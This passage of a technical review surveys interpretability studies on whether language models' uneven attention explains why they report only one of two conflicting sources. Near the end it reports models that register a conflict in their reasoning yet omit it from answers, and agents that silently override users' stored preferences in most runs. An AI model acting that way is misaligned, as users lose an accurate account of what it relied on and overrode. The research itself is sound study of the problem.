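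This problem affects Liu's study less, because all the trials use the same kind of statement and question, and attention remained the better predictor among trials with the same length and position. But rival codes could still reduce the planted code's probability other than through attention, for example if the model took in both codes and one suppressed the other in later processing. Liu hid filler text from attention in a separate experiment but never changed the attention on the planted statement, and so describes the evidence as predictive, not causal.

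In the tests with chat histories, some updates are easier to recognise than others. Among the clues about where a user lives, mentioning a new apartment in Portland is clearer than complaining about dry heat and finding a scorpion in a boot. A clearer clue could attract more attention and also be easier to interpret.

### Wrong answers despite attention to the evidence

Several studies of questions about images, though without conflicting sources, find that models often attend to the right evidence and still answer wrongly. This should be rare if low attention were the main cause of errors. One of these studies, *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025), used pictures in which people had marked the region that contained the answer. It reports that the later layers attended much more to this region than to the rest of the picture, whether or not the model then answered correctly.

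*Magnifying What Matters* (2026) found the same when models read text as an image. When they answered wrongly, their attention to the relevant passage was only slightly lower than when they answered correctly, and still well above their attention to the rest of the page.

The link was stronger in *Mind's Eye* (2026), a set of visual puzzles with several answer options. The correlation between attention to the correct option and a correct answer was 0.34 ($R^2$ of about 0.12). Even in the quarter of cases where models attended most to the correct option, they got only 35.7% right, while people got over 80%. When models chose a wrong option, they had attended to it about as much as to the correct one.

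These results show that a model can attend to evidence and still use it incorrectly. They don't refute the attention hypothesis, which is about one source getting less attention than another. But when sources conflict, some errors will probably also come from misusing evidence the model attended to, and no measure of the split would predict them.

### Choosing correctly and recognising both sources

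Most of the studies here would count "5,000 people attended" as a success, whether or not the model overlooked the other figure. In several of their tests, giving a single answer like this is the only way to succeed.

| Study | What counts as success | Could the answer report the conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Liu | A high probability for the planted code | No, the prompt stops just before the code |
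| Chao and colleagues, direct question | Recognising that the old information may no longer hold | Yes |
| Chao and colleagues, practical request | A plan that fits the new information | Yes, but it doesn't have to |
| Basavaraj and Chandel | Following the photo rather than the document | No, the model has to choose between the two |

The direct question comes closest to testing whether a model recognizes an update, but it also makes the update easier to recognize, because it names the old information and asks whether it is still true. Qwen3.5-27B passed 76% of the direct questions about direct updates, 39% of the practical requests, and 4% of the questions that assumed the old information was still true.

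On indirect updates, by contrast, GPT-5.4 gave a suitable plan in 17% of cases but recognised that the old information was outdated in only 9%. A plan can fit the new situation for reasons unrelated to the conflict, which is one reason not to treat a right choice as evidence that the model registered both sources.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tests models on documents that contradict what they learned in training, and scores whether a model points out the conflict separately from which answer it gives. Models that pointed out the conflict were much more likely to keep their learned answer, but some, particularly Gemini and Qwen models, pointed it out and then adopted the document's answer. The way a model is questioned also matters. In *Silent Arbitration* (2026), models given two incompatible instructions acknowledged the conflict in 72% of cases when asked directly and in 22%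 when just given a task. Researchers who relate attention to recognition therefore have to specify whether they mean recognition when asked directly or recognition during a task.

The two outcomes also call for different measures of attention. The natural predictor of which source a model will follow is the share of attention each source gets. Whether the model mentions both should depend on whether the *less* attended source gets enough. That would be more likely when each source's share is near 0.5 than when either source's share is 0.9.

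In *C3PO*, Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing evenness itself. Their questions combine text, audio, images and video, and in some questions the sources contradict each other. They measured the entropy of the attention split among text, audio and images in the middle layers. Entropy is 0 when one type of input gets all the attention and about 1.58 bits when all three get equal shares. In each of the three models they analysed, entropy was 0.05 to 0.17 bits higher for right answers than for wrong ones on questions with contradictory sources.

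Pooled over the models, the difference was 0.43 standard deviations. If the values follow bell curves of similar width, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62. This association is weaker than the one between image share and following a document. Two of the three models showed a similar difference on questions without any contradiction, and for one of them the difference was larger on those questions. More even attention may therefore be a sign that a model is handling a question well in general.

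Two features of the design limit how far the result applies to overlooked sources. Mukherjee and colleagues recorded attention while the models described the audio and the image in response to a separate prompt, not while they answered the question. The outcome was again whether an answer of a few words was correct, and models got no credit for mentioning the contradiction.

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have compared, item by item, the attention split with whether the model reported the conflict. Wu and colleagues calculated each source's contribution and graded every answer, but they averaged the contributions over all the test samples.

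The 400 English–Chinese pairs would be enough for a first test. For each pair, an experimenter could record how much attention each paragraph gets before the model begins its answer, and check whether the smaller of the two amounts predicts whether the model reports the conflict. Running each pair in both orders would help control for difficulty, because the same two paragraphs would appear with two different splits of attention. If the attention hypothesis is right, the model should report the conflict more often in whichever order gives the neglected paragraph more attention.

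## What does uneven attention in the early layers show?

Suppose a model answered "2,000 people attended" and, in one of its first layers, the last position of the prompt gave the first protest report nine times as much attention as the second. The skew came before the answer and favours the report that the answer came from. But it doesn't by itself show that the model lost the second report's information in the early layers, leaving the later layers with only the first report to work with.

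Whatever the early layers do, every later layer can still attend to the vectors for "5,000", because they stay in the residual stream at their own positions. Early attention does decide the answer in some experiments, but a skew alone doesn't show that it did so in this one.

### What the first layers can respond to

In the very first layer, the query at the last position comes from a vector that contains only the last token, often a colon or a line break, and its place in the input. The keys in the two reports also contain only single tokens and their places. So the attention score of "5,000" can't depend on what the user asked or on which protest the number describes. If we edit the second report so that both give 2,000, every other token keeps exactly the score it had. A first-layer skew depends on which tokens the reports contain, how many there are and where they sit. It can't be a response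 to the contradiction. (Image tokens carry more information from the start, because a separate network has already processed the picture, but that network has usually not seen the question.)

With each successive layer, attention can depend on more of the context. Oskin measured this in Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, numbered from 0. Most of the attention on distant commas, articles and newlines came from heads in layer 0. The heads whose scores changed when distant tokens moved by up to 64 positions clustered in layer 1. The heads that copy from earlier text were much higher, in layers 15 to 22. When the model retrieved a hidden code from far back in a document, its attention to the distant text peaked at layer 15.

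Attention sinks make the ratio in an early layer even harder to interpret. In layer 2, sinks take most of the attention and leave only about 8% for anything more than 64 tokens back, so a nine-to-one ratio between two distant reports may describe the split of a very small amount of attention. But in layer 0, sinks took only 35% to 39% of the attention, about the same as in layer 13.

The same measurements also show that the difference between early and late layers is not sharp, since some early heads attend to distant content and late layers give much of their attention to nearby tokens. With sinks left out, nearby tokens received 48% to 57% of the attention in every group of layers, and distant content words received 18% or 19%. Distant content was the largest single target for 145 of the 256 heads in layers 15 to 22, and for 345 of the 768 heads in the other layers.

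*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* tested more directly whether the pattern depends on the text. It moved a ten-word window along a text one word at a time, so that each word took every position, and measured how much each position mattered to the next-word prediction at each layer. In the early layers of Llama-3-8B and GPT-Neo, the first two positions accounted for more than 25% of the total importance, compared with 20% under an even split. Scrambling the words barely changed the pattern at any layer (the correlation was above 0.99). Averaging over many words hides any preference for particular content, so the model may still respond to content in a given input. But the first words have some advantage regardless of what they say, and we should expect the first protest report to benefit from it even when the reports agree.

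### One early skew, three outcomes

A hypothetical model has two layers and an input of four positions: the first report, the second report, the question and the last position, where the answer begins. Each layer keeps half of what a position already held and fills the other half through attention. In layer 1, the last position gives 0.9 of its attention to the first report and 0.1 to the second, while the question gives all of its attention to the second report.

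What happens next depends on layer 2. The table shows how much of the final vector at the last position comes from each report.

| Where the last position attends in layer 2 | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to the first report, 0.1 to the second | 0.675 | 0.075 |
| 0.1 to the first report, 0.9 to the second | 0.275 | 0.475 |
| Only to the question | 0.225 | 0.275 |

The early skew is the same in all three rows. In the top row it persists, and the second report ends up with a ninth of the first report's influence. In the middle row the model later attends more to the second report, which more than offsets the early skew.

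In the bottom row, the second report has slightly more influence than the first, even though the last position gives the first report nine times as much attention over both layers combined. The last position never gives the second report more than 0.1 of its attention. But half of what the question's position holds after layer 1 came from the second report, and the last position takes in that information in layer 2.

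This calculation is a small case of attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema introduced in 2020 to track how attention spreads across positions over several layers. If $W_\ell$ is the table of attention weights in layer $\ell$, averaged over its heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every position as it is, then rollout computes

$$R=\tfrac12(W_L+I)\cdots\tfrac12(W_2+I)\,\tfrac12(W_1+I).$$

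The last row of $R$ shows how much of each input position reaches the final position. Wu, Wang and colleagues use the same idea in their theory of position bias to work out which positions gain influence with depth, as do Herasimchyk and colleagues in theirs.

Rollout avoids judging a source by one layer's weights, but it still treats weight as if it were information. The bottom row would be the same if nothing but a comma had reached the question from the second report. Averaging over heads can also hide the few that matter, and the formula leaves out everything a layer does within a single position. For this reason, *Layer-wise Positional Bias* instead tracked how changes in the vector at each position affected the prediction as the input went from blank to complete.

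In the paper's results, the last two of the ten positions had about 30% to 40% of the importance in the early layers, and the last position had nearly all of it in the final layer. The paper describes this as a growing recency bias. Part of it is unavoidable, because the model computes its prediction from the vector at the last position, so any information it uses from earlier words has to reach that position by the final layer. A high score for the last position in a late layer therefore doesn't mean that the earlier words no longer affect the prediction.

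Some of this movement starts in the earliest layers and over very short distances. When Oskin traced the contributions to the key of a distant token in Mistral-7B, the token itself contributed a vector of length 4.9, and the four tokens before it contributed 2.6, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.3. Heads in the first two layers that attend one token back seem to do much of this. In the second protest report, they could write part of "5,000" into the position of "people". A researcher who looked only at the last position would see little attention to the second report in these layers, and would miss that other positions were already combining information from it for later layers to use.

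The model also runs through all its layers again for every token it writes. After writing "One report gives 2,000", it can therefore attend to the second report before writing the next token. A model that reasons at length before answering can attend to the reports from hundreds of positions, and the end of the prompt, where the early skew occurs, is only one of them.

### Where the studies find their effects

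Three of the studies discussed so far report results by layer. All three find the clearest effects in later layers, although they measure different things. If the early layers settled which source a model uses, we might expect the largest differences there.

Wu and colleagues measured the size of the imbalance in Llama-3 and found that the English paragraph's lead was largest in the upper layers, above the reversal in layers 11 to 14. But a gap in vector length can grow without the split becoming more uneven. If two sources contribute vectors of length 0.02 and 0.01 in an early layer and 0.20 and 0.10 in a late one, the gap is ten times larger in the late layer, but the ratio is still two. They also did not report limiting their added attention to particular layers, so the resulting improvement does not show in which layers the imbalance caused harm.

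Chao and colleagues examined what goes wrong more directly by comparing right and wrong answers about outdated chats. Attention differed most clearly in the middle layers, but the groups were too small to identify exactly which layers.

Basavaraj and Chandel measured how attention at the last token of the prompt responds when a document contradicts a photo. In InternVL3 and Qwen2-VL, the photo's share of attention rose by almost 4 percentage points in the last third of the layers and changed very little on average in the first two thirds. For both LLaVA models, the same calculation gives a change of less than half a point. The early and middle layers therefore divided their attention in much the same way whether the document was true or false.

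A constant early skew could still do harm. A model that always gives photos too little attention would do well only as long as the documents were right. But the skew would have to vary between questions to explain why the same model follows the photo on one and the document on another. The image share that predicted these choices was an average over all layers, so we don't know whether the early layers contributed to the prediction.

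Uneven attention in the late layers calls for the same caution. By the last third of its layers, a model may already favour one answer and so attend more to the source that supports it. The uneven attention would then result from the model's choice rather than cause it, however closely the two matched.

### Masking heads at different depths

The best evidence that the early layers matter comes from an experiment that removed attention heads and checked the models' answers. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave models a few worked examples with a hidden arithmetic operation, such as "8 ? 6 = 14" and "3 ? 5 = 8", and then asked for "6 ? 3". One example followed a different operation, as in "7 ? 2 = 5". The examples are the conflicting sources, and the operation that most of them follow determines the right answer. In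 a second task, the models learned invented words from examples, one of which gave the wrong translation.

A single bad example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by 58 in the worst case, and its effect depended on its position in the list. When Qwen3-4B switched from a right answer to a wrong one in the arithmetic task, it used the bad example's operation 81% of the time, and Llama-3.2-3B did so 71% of the time. A model choosing at random between the two wrong operations would match the bad example half the time, so the models do seem to have been following it.

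Jiao and colleagues then looked for heads that made the models vulnerable. They scored each head by multiplying two numbers: the average attention it gave to each token of an example, and its sensitivity, which is how much its output changed when that example was wrong:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\lVert o_{\text{wrong}}-o_{\text{right}}\rVert}{\lVert o_{\text{right}}\rVert}.$$

Here $o$ is the head's output vector near the end of the prompt. Across heads, the attention a head gave to an example was only weakly correlated with its sensitivity, meaning how much its output changed when the example was wrong. This is a good reason not to infer influence directly from an attention map.

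The heads with the highest combined scores were mostly in what Jiao and colleagues call early-to-middle layers. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, that label covers heads anywhere below layer 30, so some of them are in the last third. A separate search found "susceptible" heads, whose support for the right operation over the wrong one dropped most when a bad example appeared. These were mostly in the last layers.

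The researchers masked each group of heads in turn, and random heads as a control. The table gives the relative change in accuracy on the arithmetic task with a bad example present, after masking 5, 8 or 10 heads.

| Model | Early-to-middle heads | Late heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +1.6%, +4.9%, +8.5% | +10.3%, +8.4%, +8.2% | −0.9%, −2.3%, −4.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.9%, +0.9%, +1.6% | +1.6%, +1.9%, +1.9% | −0.4%, −2.1%, −4.2% |
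| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0%, +11.1%, +8.2% | +0.9%, +4.3%, +1.3% | −0.7%, −2.2%, −4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.9%, +4.6%, +2.0% | +1.3%, +2.0%, +1.4% | −0.9%, −2.6%, −4.9% |

Masking the chosen heads almost always improved accuracy, while masking random heads always reduced it, so the search did find heads that contribute to the errors. The paper's headline gain of over 10% is the best result for each group. The average gain across the table was 4.1% for the early-to-middle heads and 3.6% for the late ones. These gains are relative, so an 11.1% gain would raise a model's accuracy from 60% to about 67%. The reported margins are mostly between 1 and 1.5 points, so some of the smaller gains are hard to distinguish from zero.

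Masking the early-to-middle heads made the damage depend less on the bad example's position, reducing the variance between positions by 12% to 23%. In Qwen3-4B, it also reduced how far the top late heads moved towards the wrong operation. Both results fit the attention hypothesis, since we would expect them if some heads gave too much weight to one position and later heads acted on the result.

But masking a head removes its entire output. The head could lower accuracy because it attends too much to one example, or because it passes on a wrong operation that it would pick up with any amount of attention. An experimenter could distinguish these by spreading the head's attention evenly over the examples and leaving the rest of the head unchanged. If accuracy rose as much as it did with masking, the uneven attention would be the likely cause.

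The test also rewards something close to the failure we want to explain. A model gets full marks if it ignores the one example that disagrees with the others, and no credit for pointing out the disagreement. The study therefore supports the claim that particular heads influence which source a model follows, but gives no evidence about whether those heads keep it from reporting a conflict.

The early-to-middle heads were also more task-specific than the late heads. In Qwen3-4B, the arithmetic and invented-word tasks shared only 4 of their top 20 early-to-middle heads, but 10 of their top 20 late heads. When Jiao and colleagues took ten late heads from the invented-word task and masked them in the arithmetic task, accuracy still rose by 3.8% on average. An early skew found on one kind of question may therefore be a poor guide to other kinds.

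### Removing a single early connection

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, made a much narrower change. They trained small transformers on invented sentences about people, some of which followed rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder" and some of which broke them. A final round of fine-tuning used only sentences that followed the rules.

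The researchers then gave the models sentences that mentioned Bob and ended with words like "works as a". One layer at a time, they set the last token's attention to "Bob" to zero and rescaled the remaining weights. This raised the probability of a job that broke the rule, most in the early layers and progressively less in deeper ones. They also copied the output of the first layer's attention from a sentence that triggered a rule into one that didn't, which made the job required by the rule more likely.

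Here early attention clearly does cause behaviour, and the change is precise enough to rule out most other explanations. We would also expect early attention to matter in this kind of task, because whether a rule applies depends on one word, and the first layer can recognise "Bob" without using the rest of the sentence. But to detect that two protest reports disagree, the model has to work out that both numbers describe the same crowd, which the first layer can't do.

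How much depended on the first layer also varied with the order of the training data. Some models had seen few rule-breaking sentences at first and more later, while others had seen a constant proportion. Both groups saw the same number in total, but removing first-layer attention to "Bob" did much more damage in the first group.

A separate copying task shows how large such differences can be. Two-layer networks had to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples they were given. Removing the second layer's attention affected networks that could do both differently, depending on their training. If training had mixed the tasks evenly from the start, accuracy fell to 52% and 43% on the two tasks. If training had begun mostly with copying the last symbol, accuracy fell to 2% on copying the first symbol but stayed at 99% on copying the last. So networks with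 the same design and similar abilities can depend on attention in different places, and a layer that matters in one model may not matter in another.

### When a source becomes usable too late

Early attention can also matter because of what happens right after it. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave models a false statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and then asked about the tower, either by name or with a picture. The conflict is between the input and what the model learned in training, rather than between two sources in the input, but the experiments show why depth matters.

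Models generally relied more on their training when the prompt showed a picture of something than when it gave the name. The gap was largest for Gemma-3-12B on questions about which country a building is in. It gave the answer it had learned in training 2% of the time when the prompt named the building and 83% of the time when the prompt showed it. The gap varied a lot between models and questions, and the larger Gemma-3-27B had almost none.

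To find out why, the researchers blocked the tokens that named or showed the building from attending to the false statement. They started with the first layer and extended the blocking upwards step by step. When the prompt used a name, the models shifted strongly towards the remembered answer, and the shift often peaked once the blocking reached the middle layers. When the prompt used a picture, the blocking made little difference.

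For names, the effect came mostly through the MLPs, the parts of each layer that work on one position at a time and help recall facts learned in training. Restoring the MLPs' normal outputs while keeping the attention blocked largely cancelled the shift. Early attention to the false statement had suppressed the model's recall of the true location. This recall takes place in the early and middle layers, so attention in later layers would have been too late to affect it.

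Pictures seem to miss this window because the model needs more layers to identify what they show. Paraselli and colleagues took the picture's vectors from a later layer, in a run without the false statement, and put them into the first layer. With a recognisable Eiffel Tower from the start, the models gave the remembered answer about as rarely as they did for names. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably close the gap between pictures and names.

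This is another possible reason for an early skew towards text when a caption contradicts a photo. The image vectors may receive little attention because they don't yet represent "dog" or "cat" in a form that a text-based query can match. If so, adding attention in the first layers would deliver information that the model can't yet use, and adding the same amount in the middle layers might work much better. The Eiffel Tower experiment doesn't completely separate timing from attention, though, because vectors that the model can recognise earlier may also receive more attention and attend differently themselves. Paraselli and colleagues didn't measure either effect.

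### What an early skew justifies

If the last position of the prompt gives the first report nine times as much attention as the second in layers 2 to 5, we can start by changing the attention in those layers alone and seeing whether the model begins to report the conflict. If nothing changes, the model probably made up for the skew in later layers or got the second report's figure by another route. If detection improves, early attention has some effect, but it may work by changing the queries of later heads. To find out, we would need to hold the later attention fixed.

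There is more reason to suspect the skew if it follows a report's content when we swap the order of the reports, and if other positions, such as those of the question, also attend less to the same report. There is less reason if the skew is just as strong when the reports agree, or if unrelated text in the same place receives equally little attention. A skew in the early layers is a candidate location to test, but calling it the mechanism would be a guess until someone changes it and checks the effect on the answers.

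## Can a model register both sources and still report only one?

A model might answer "2,000 people attended" even after processing both protest reports correctly. The 2,000 figure could outweigh the 5,000 figure when the model generates its answer, or the model could detect the disagreement and leave it out.

An answer that reports only one source looks the same whether the model overlooked the other or registered it and left it out, so researchers have looked inside models for traces of the omitted source. They have also compared what models write when asked about a disagreement with what they write when not asked.

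### Conflict signals in the residual stream

Yang and colleagues looked for such traces with ContextConflict, a dataset of 5,781 items. Each item has a question and several passages that clash in one of six ways. Three types have a right answer: one passage is false (misinformation), the passages lead to different conclusions (inferential), or the answer changed over time (temporal). The other three call for a balanced summary, because the passages take opposing views (perspective), give different levels of detail (granularity), or describe different people or things with the same name (ambiguity). Granularity and ambiguity items aren't strict contradictions, since all their passages can be true at once.

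For each item, the researchers made a consistent version by keeping only passages that agree. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on both versions, saved the residual stream at the last token, and trained a probe at each layer to tell conflicting inputs from consistent ones. For most types of conflict, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle to late layers. Temporal and ambiguity conflicts became detectable earliest, while conflicts that require inference or outside knowledge became detectable in later layers. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern.

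The residual stream was also biased towards the first passage. To measure this, Yang and colleagues gave the model each passage on its own and averaged the resulting vectors to get a neutral centre. When the model was given all the passages together, its vector at every layer was shifted from this centre towards the first passage. They conclude that models often detect a conflict internally but still rely too much on earlier evidence.

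This is close to the rival explanation, but the lean toward the first passage could come from greater attention to it or from later processing that favours it, and the study didn't measure attention weights. The study also measured only the direction of the shift, so the lean could be consistent but quite small.

### How much each source contributes to the answer

The study's estimates of how much each passage contributed to a summary are Shapley values, which come from a method in game theory for dividing credit among contributors. A small separate model, Llama-3.2-1B, reads some of the sources and computes how likely the finished answer is. The score $v$ is the average log-probability per token. Suppose the scores for an answer about the protest are:

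| Sources shown | $v$ |
|---|---|
| Neither | −3.0 |
| First report only | −1.2 |
| Second report only | −2.4 |
| Both | −1.0 |

The first report raises the score by 1.8 on its own and by 1.4 when added after the second, so its contribution is the average, 1.6. The second raises it by 0.6 on its own and by 0.2 when added after the first, so its contribution is 0.4. Their shares are therefore 80% and 20%. With more than two sources, the method averages over all the orders in which they could be added.

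A balance score then summarises how uneven the shares are, from 0 (equal) to 1 (everything from one source). For two sources, it is the difference between the shares, which is 0.6 here. On 108 answers, the measure agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, but that agreement was only moderate (Cohen's kappa of about 0.5).

The first passage's 69.0% share in Llama-3.1-8B's summaries comes from the ambiguity items. On perspective items, where the views do clash, its share was 35.0%, when an even split would give it about 22%. On granularity items, its share was 38.4%, compared with about 19% for an even split. When the experimenters shuffled the ambiguity passages, whichever one came first still supplied 59.0%, so most of the first passage's lead comes from its position.

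However, Shapley shares describe the text of the answer, not the computation that produced it. If the answer is just "2,000 people attended", the second report makes that sentence less likely. The method sets negative contributions to zero, so the first report gets 100% whether the model missed the second report or registered and rejected it.

### What a probe can't show

A high AUC doesn't necessarily mean the model recognises a contradiction. Yang and colleagues made most of the consistent versions by removing passages, so these inputs are shorter and contain fewer pieces of evidence. A temporal item has only 2.3 passages on average, and the consistent version may keep just one. A probe could do well by detecting whether the input has one passage or two.

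Length can't explain everything, though. In one subset, the news articles disagreed only in emphasis. The consistent versions of these items also had fewer articles, yet the probes performed close to chance. That makes it less likely that the probes were just counting passages, but also suggests that the conflict signal is weak when the disagreement is subtle. A cleaner comparison would keep both protest reports and change only the 5,000 to 2,000.

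Even if a probe detects contradictions, it shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. A probe could probably also detect whether a report is in the past tense, but that wouldn't show that the tense determined the answer. The AUC is also calculated over all the items together. To support the rival explanation, the probe would have to detect the conflict in the cases where the answer was one-sided.

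*Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the conflict signal while models reasoned. The study used more than 7,500 chains of reasoning from three models that accept images. In some inputs, a text contradicted a picture. In others, the picture or the text contradicted what the model had learned in training. A language model marked the stretches of active conflict, where the reasoning relied on incompatible facts. Between 78% and 90% of the chains contained at least one such stretch.

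Simple probes identified these stretches with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.99 when each stretch was scored by the probe's strongest response anywhere in it. The signal was strongest in layers 15 to 22 of the two smaller models and continued as deep as layer 39 in the third. Detection was much less reliable for single tokens, where the probe missed 46.6% of those marked as conflicting.

This study avoids the problem of missing passages, but its labels come from the model's own written reasoning, so the probe detects conflicts that have already shown up in the text. It can't show whether a model has registered a conflict it writes nothing about. Tang and colleagues also designed the inputs to provoke conflicts, so the high rates don't show how often conflicts occur in ordinary use.

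### Does changing the signal change the answer?

Researchers can go beyond probes by steering the model, which means adding a vector to its residual stream while it runs. If the answer changes as expected, the model must use something the vector affects.

Yang and colleagues used 20% of the items to compute the average difference between the neutral centre and the vector for all the passages together, then added the resulting direction to the model's internal vectors on the rest. They also tried context-aware steering, a more general method that makes the model rely more on its input without targeting the lean. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are below. Higher accuracy and lower balance scores (here on a scale of 0 to 100) are better.

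| Conflict type | Measure | No steering | Context-aware steering | Towards the neutral centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferential | Accuracy | 24.8 | 34.2 | 37.0 |
| Misinformation | Accuracy | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Temporal | Accuracy | 19.5 | 34.7 | 38.7 |
| Ambiguity | Balance | 41.5 | 35.7 | 30.8 |
| Granularity | Balance | 34.4 | 28.7 | 25.8 |
| Perspective | Balance | 36.9 | 33.5 | 27.7 |

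The largest gain from the targeted method was 19.2 points, on temporal conflicts, for a model that started from a very low score. Context-aware steering, the general method, gained 15.2 points on the same conflicts, so only about a fifth of the gain depended on targeting the model's lean toward one source. GPT-OSS-20B, which already got 63.2% of the temporal items right, gained only 0.9 points from the targeted method and 2.3 from the general one. Its summaries of granularity conflicts became slightly less balanced with either method.

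The results suggest that the lean does some harm. They don't show that the model uses the conflict signal, because the vector the researchers added isn't the one their probes detected. They also don't rule out uneven attention as a cause, since adding a vector to the residual stream can change which passages later layers attend to. The added vector was the same for every item of a given type, so it couldn't have supplied a missing fact such as the 5,000, which the model still had to get from the passages.

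*Hidden Commitment* (Assefa and Cho, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a model can choose a source without mentioning the conflict. Assefa and Cho gave two very small models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Gemma 3 1B, pairs of documents with incompatible answers, such as 1996 and 1989 for the release of the first Pokémon game. In Qwen, one direction at layer 13 of 24 showed which document the answer came from, with an AUC of 0.994.

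That figure is less impressive than it looks because the vectors came from the tokens around the answer, where the model was already producing one of the two dates. Probes at the end of the prompt did much worse. But steering along this direction raised the share of answers taken from the second document from 51.5% to 74.7%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 32.2%. Steering along a random direction had almost no effect.

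Whether the answer mentioned the conflict depended on a different direction, which was clearest at layer 17 just before the answer began. This direction was harder to read, with an AUC of 0.77. Even when the prompt asked Qwen to describe any disagreement, only 35.3% of 1,500 answers did so. Assefa and Cho steered the model towards mentioning the conflict on 109 questions where this prompt had failed. This worked in 29 cases at the highest strength, and in 46 when they added a second direction that discouraged settling on one answer.

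In those 46 cases, the model evidently could still use the neglected document, because it could state the conflict without any added attention to that document. But it may not have registered the conflict before the steering, since it could still attend to both documents afterward and may have compared them only then. The main results for this kind of steering also come entirely from conflicting pairs, so they don't show whether it makes the model report conflicts even when the documents agree.

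### Information that is present but doesn't decide the answer

Jiao and colleagues found that models given one bad worked example encoded both the right operation and the wrong one. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) report something similar for pictures in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*. They showed ten models pictures of objects with altered properties, such as a blue banana, and asked about the objects. The pictures conflicted with what the models had learned in training.

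Models that answered "yellow" represented the blue about as strongly as models that answered correctly. Probes could read the altered property from the early layers with an AUC above 0.86, and did almost equally well whether the model answered correctly or not. How strongly the model represented the property hardly predicted its answer (a correlation of 0.20). The gap between the final scores for "blue" and "yellow" predicted the answer much better (0.85), but that gap is nearly the same thing as the answer.

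Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models register the colour but fail to use it in their answers. Another of their experiments complicates this conclusion. In a run with the blue banana, they replaced vectors at an intermediate layer with those from a run with a yellow banana. This changed the answer from blue to yellow in at most 1% of cases when they replaced only the vector at the last position, but in 60% to 84% when they replaced the vectors at every position. The image tokens accounted for nearly all of the effect of replacing every vector.

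So at that depth, the decisive information about the colour was still in the image tokens, and later attention had to carry it to the last position. A source can therefore be well represented at its own tokens and still have little influence on the answer, because later heads take too little from it. What the paper calls a failure of arbitration could partly be a failure of attention. To rule this out, we would need to find that the colour is represented as strongly at the last position when the model answers wrongly as when it answers correctly.

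### Asking the model outright

If a model notices a disagreement but doesn't report it, asking about the disagreement should reveal it. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, tested this on tax cases. They added a sentence that contradicted one of the facts, such as a statement that a couple files jointly when the case also said they file separately. The models had to return the tax owed, or "null" if the facts didn't determine it.

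Four of the six models (GPT-5 mini, Qwen3.7-Plus, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5) were accurate on ordinary cases. On the contradictory cases, they gave the original answer 63% to 76% of the time and returned null at most 15% of the time. When asked in a separate prompt whether the facts were consistent, the same models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. Withholding answers whenever they flagged a contradiction lowered accuracy on ordinary cases by at most about 5 points, so they weren't simply flagging everything.

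The models could only return a number or null, so they could not give a figure and also mention the problem. But they did use null when a necessary fact was missing. In those cases, they gave the original answer less than 2% of the time.

Cattan and colleagues found that a model can also recognise disagreements in real search results if it has to look for them. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify the type of conflict, if any, before writing its answer, without telling it whether there was one. On questions where opinions or research results conflicted, the share of appropriate answers rose from 36.2% to 73.3%. On questions with no conflict, it fell slightly, from 78.4% to 74.7%, so the model wasn't simply presenting every question as a debate.

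But these results show only what a model can do when asked. The request may prompt a comparison that the model would not otherwise have made, perhaps by changing its attention. If the request comes after the two reports, it cannot change the vectors at the reports' own tokens, because each position can attend only to earlier ones. But it does change how later positions use those vectors, including how much they attend to each report. Better detection after a direct question, which Wu and colleagues also found, therefore fits both accounts.

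### Conflicts that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer

A model's written reasoning can give more direct evidence. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* compared the reasoning of five recent models with the short justifications they gave to users when a document contradicted something the model had learned in training. About a third of the justifications flagged the conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged it noticeably more often in their reasoning than in their justifications, so these three models sometimes register a conflict without reporting it to the user.

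In most failures, the model doesn't seem to have registered both sources, because the most common failure was to follow the document without flagging anything. But a model may register a conflict without mentioning it in its written reasoning, since Claude Sonnet 5 flagged conflicts much more often in its justifications than in its reasoning.

Because these conflicts involve only one document, a competing document can't have drawn attention away and caused the model to leave them unmentioned. The same applies to the conflicting instructions in *Silent Arbitration*, which models acknowledged far more often when asked directly than during a task. But another 36% of the task answers mentioned some tension without calling the instructions incompatible. A strict scorer would count these as failures to report the conflict, although the model had clearly registered something.

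Sometimes the output format leaves no room for a warning. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* examined 1,383 runs in which a user's stored preferences conflicted with an agent's written procedures. The agents stated the conflict in 5.1% of runs, stopped to ask in 5.9%, and disclosed nothing in 89.0%. In 887 of the runs, they resolved the conflict by calling a software tool, and 98.8% of those runs contained no accompanying text. But even in 70% of the runs that did contain text, the agent mentioned neither the conflict nor the source it had overridden.

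### How both accounts could be partly true

Uneven attention and later competition between possible answers can together make a model omit a source. Suppose that, when the model begins its answer, "2,000" from the first report has a score of 3.0 and "5,000" from the second has a score of 2.5. If these are the only options, the softmax gives them probabilities of 62% and 38%. A model that always writes the most likely token will write "2,000" every time and leave out the second report's figure, even though its score was nearly as high. A small difference in attention could produce that gap in scores.

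Giving the second report more attention might raise its score to 3.2. The model would then write "5,000 people attended", which is just as one-sided. To report the disagreement, it has to begin with something like "One report says", and that opening has to score higher than both figures. Extra attention might help by making the second figure strong enough for the model to register a contradiction. A prompt or a steering vector might help by making such an opening more likely, even if attention stays the same.

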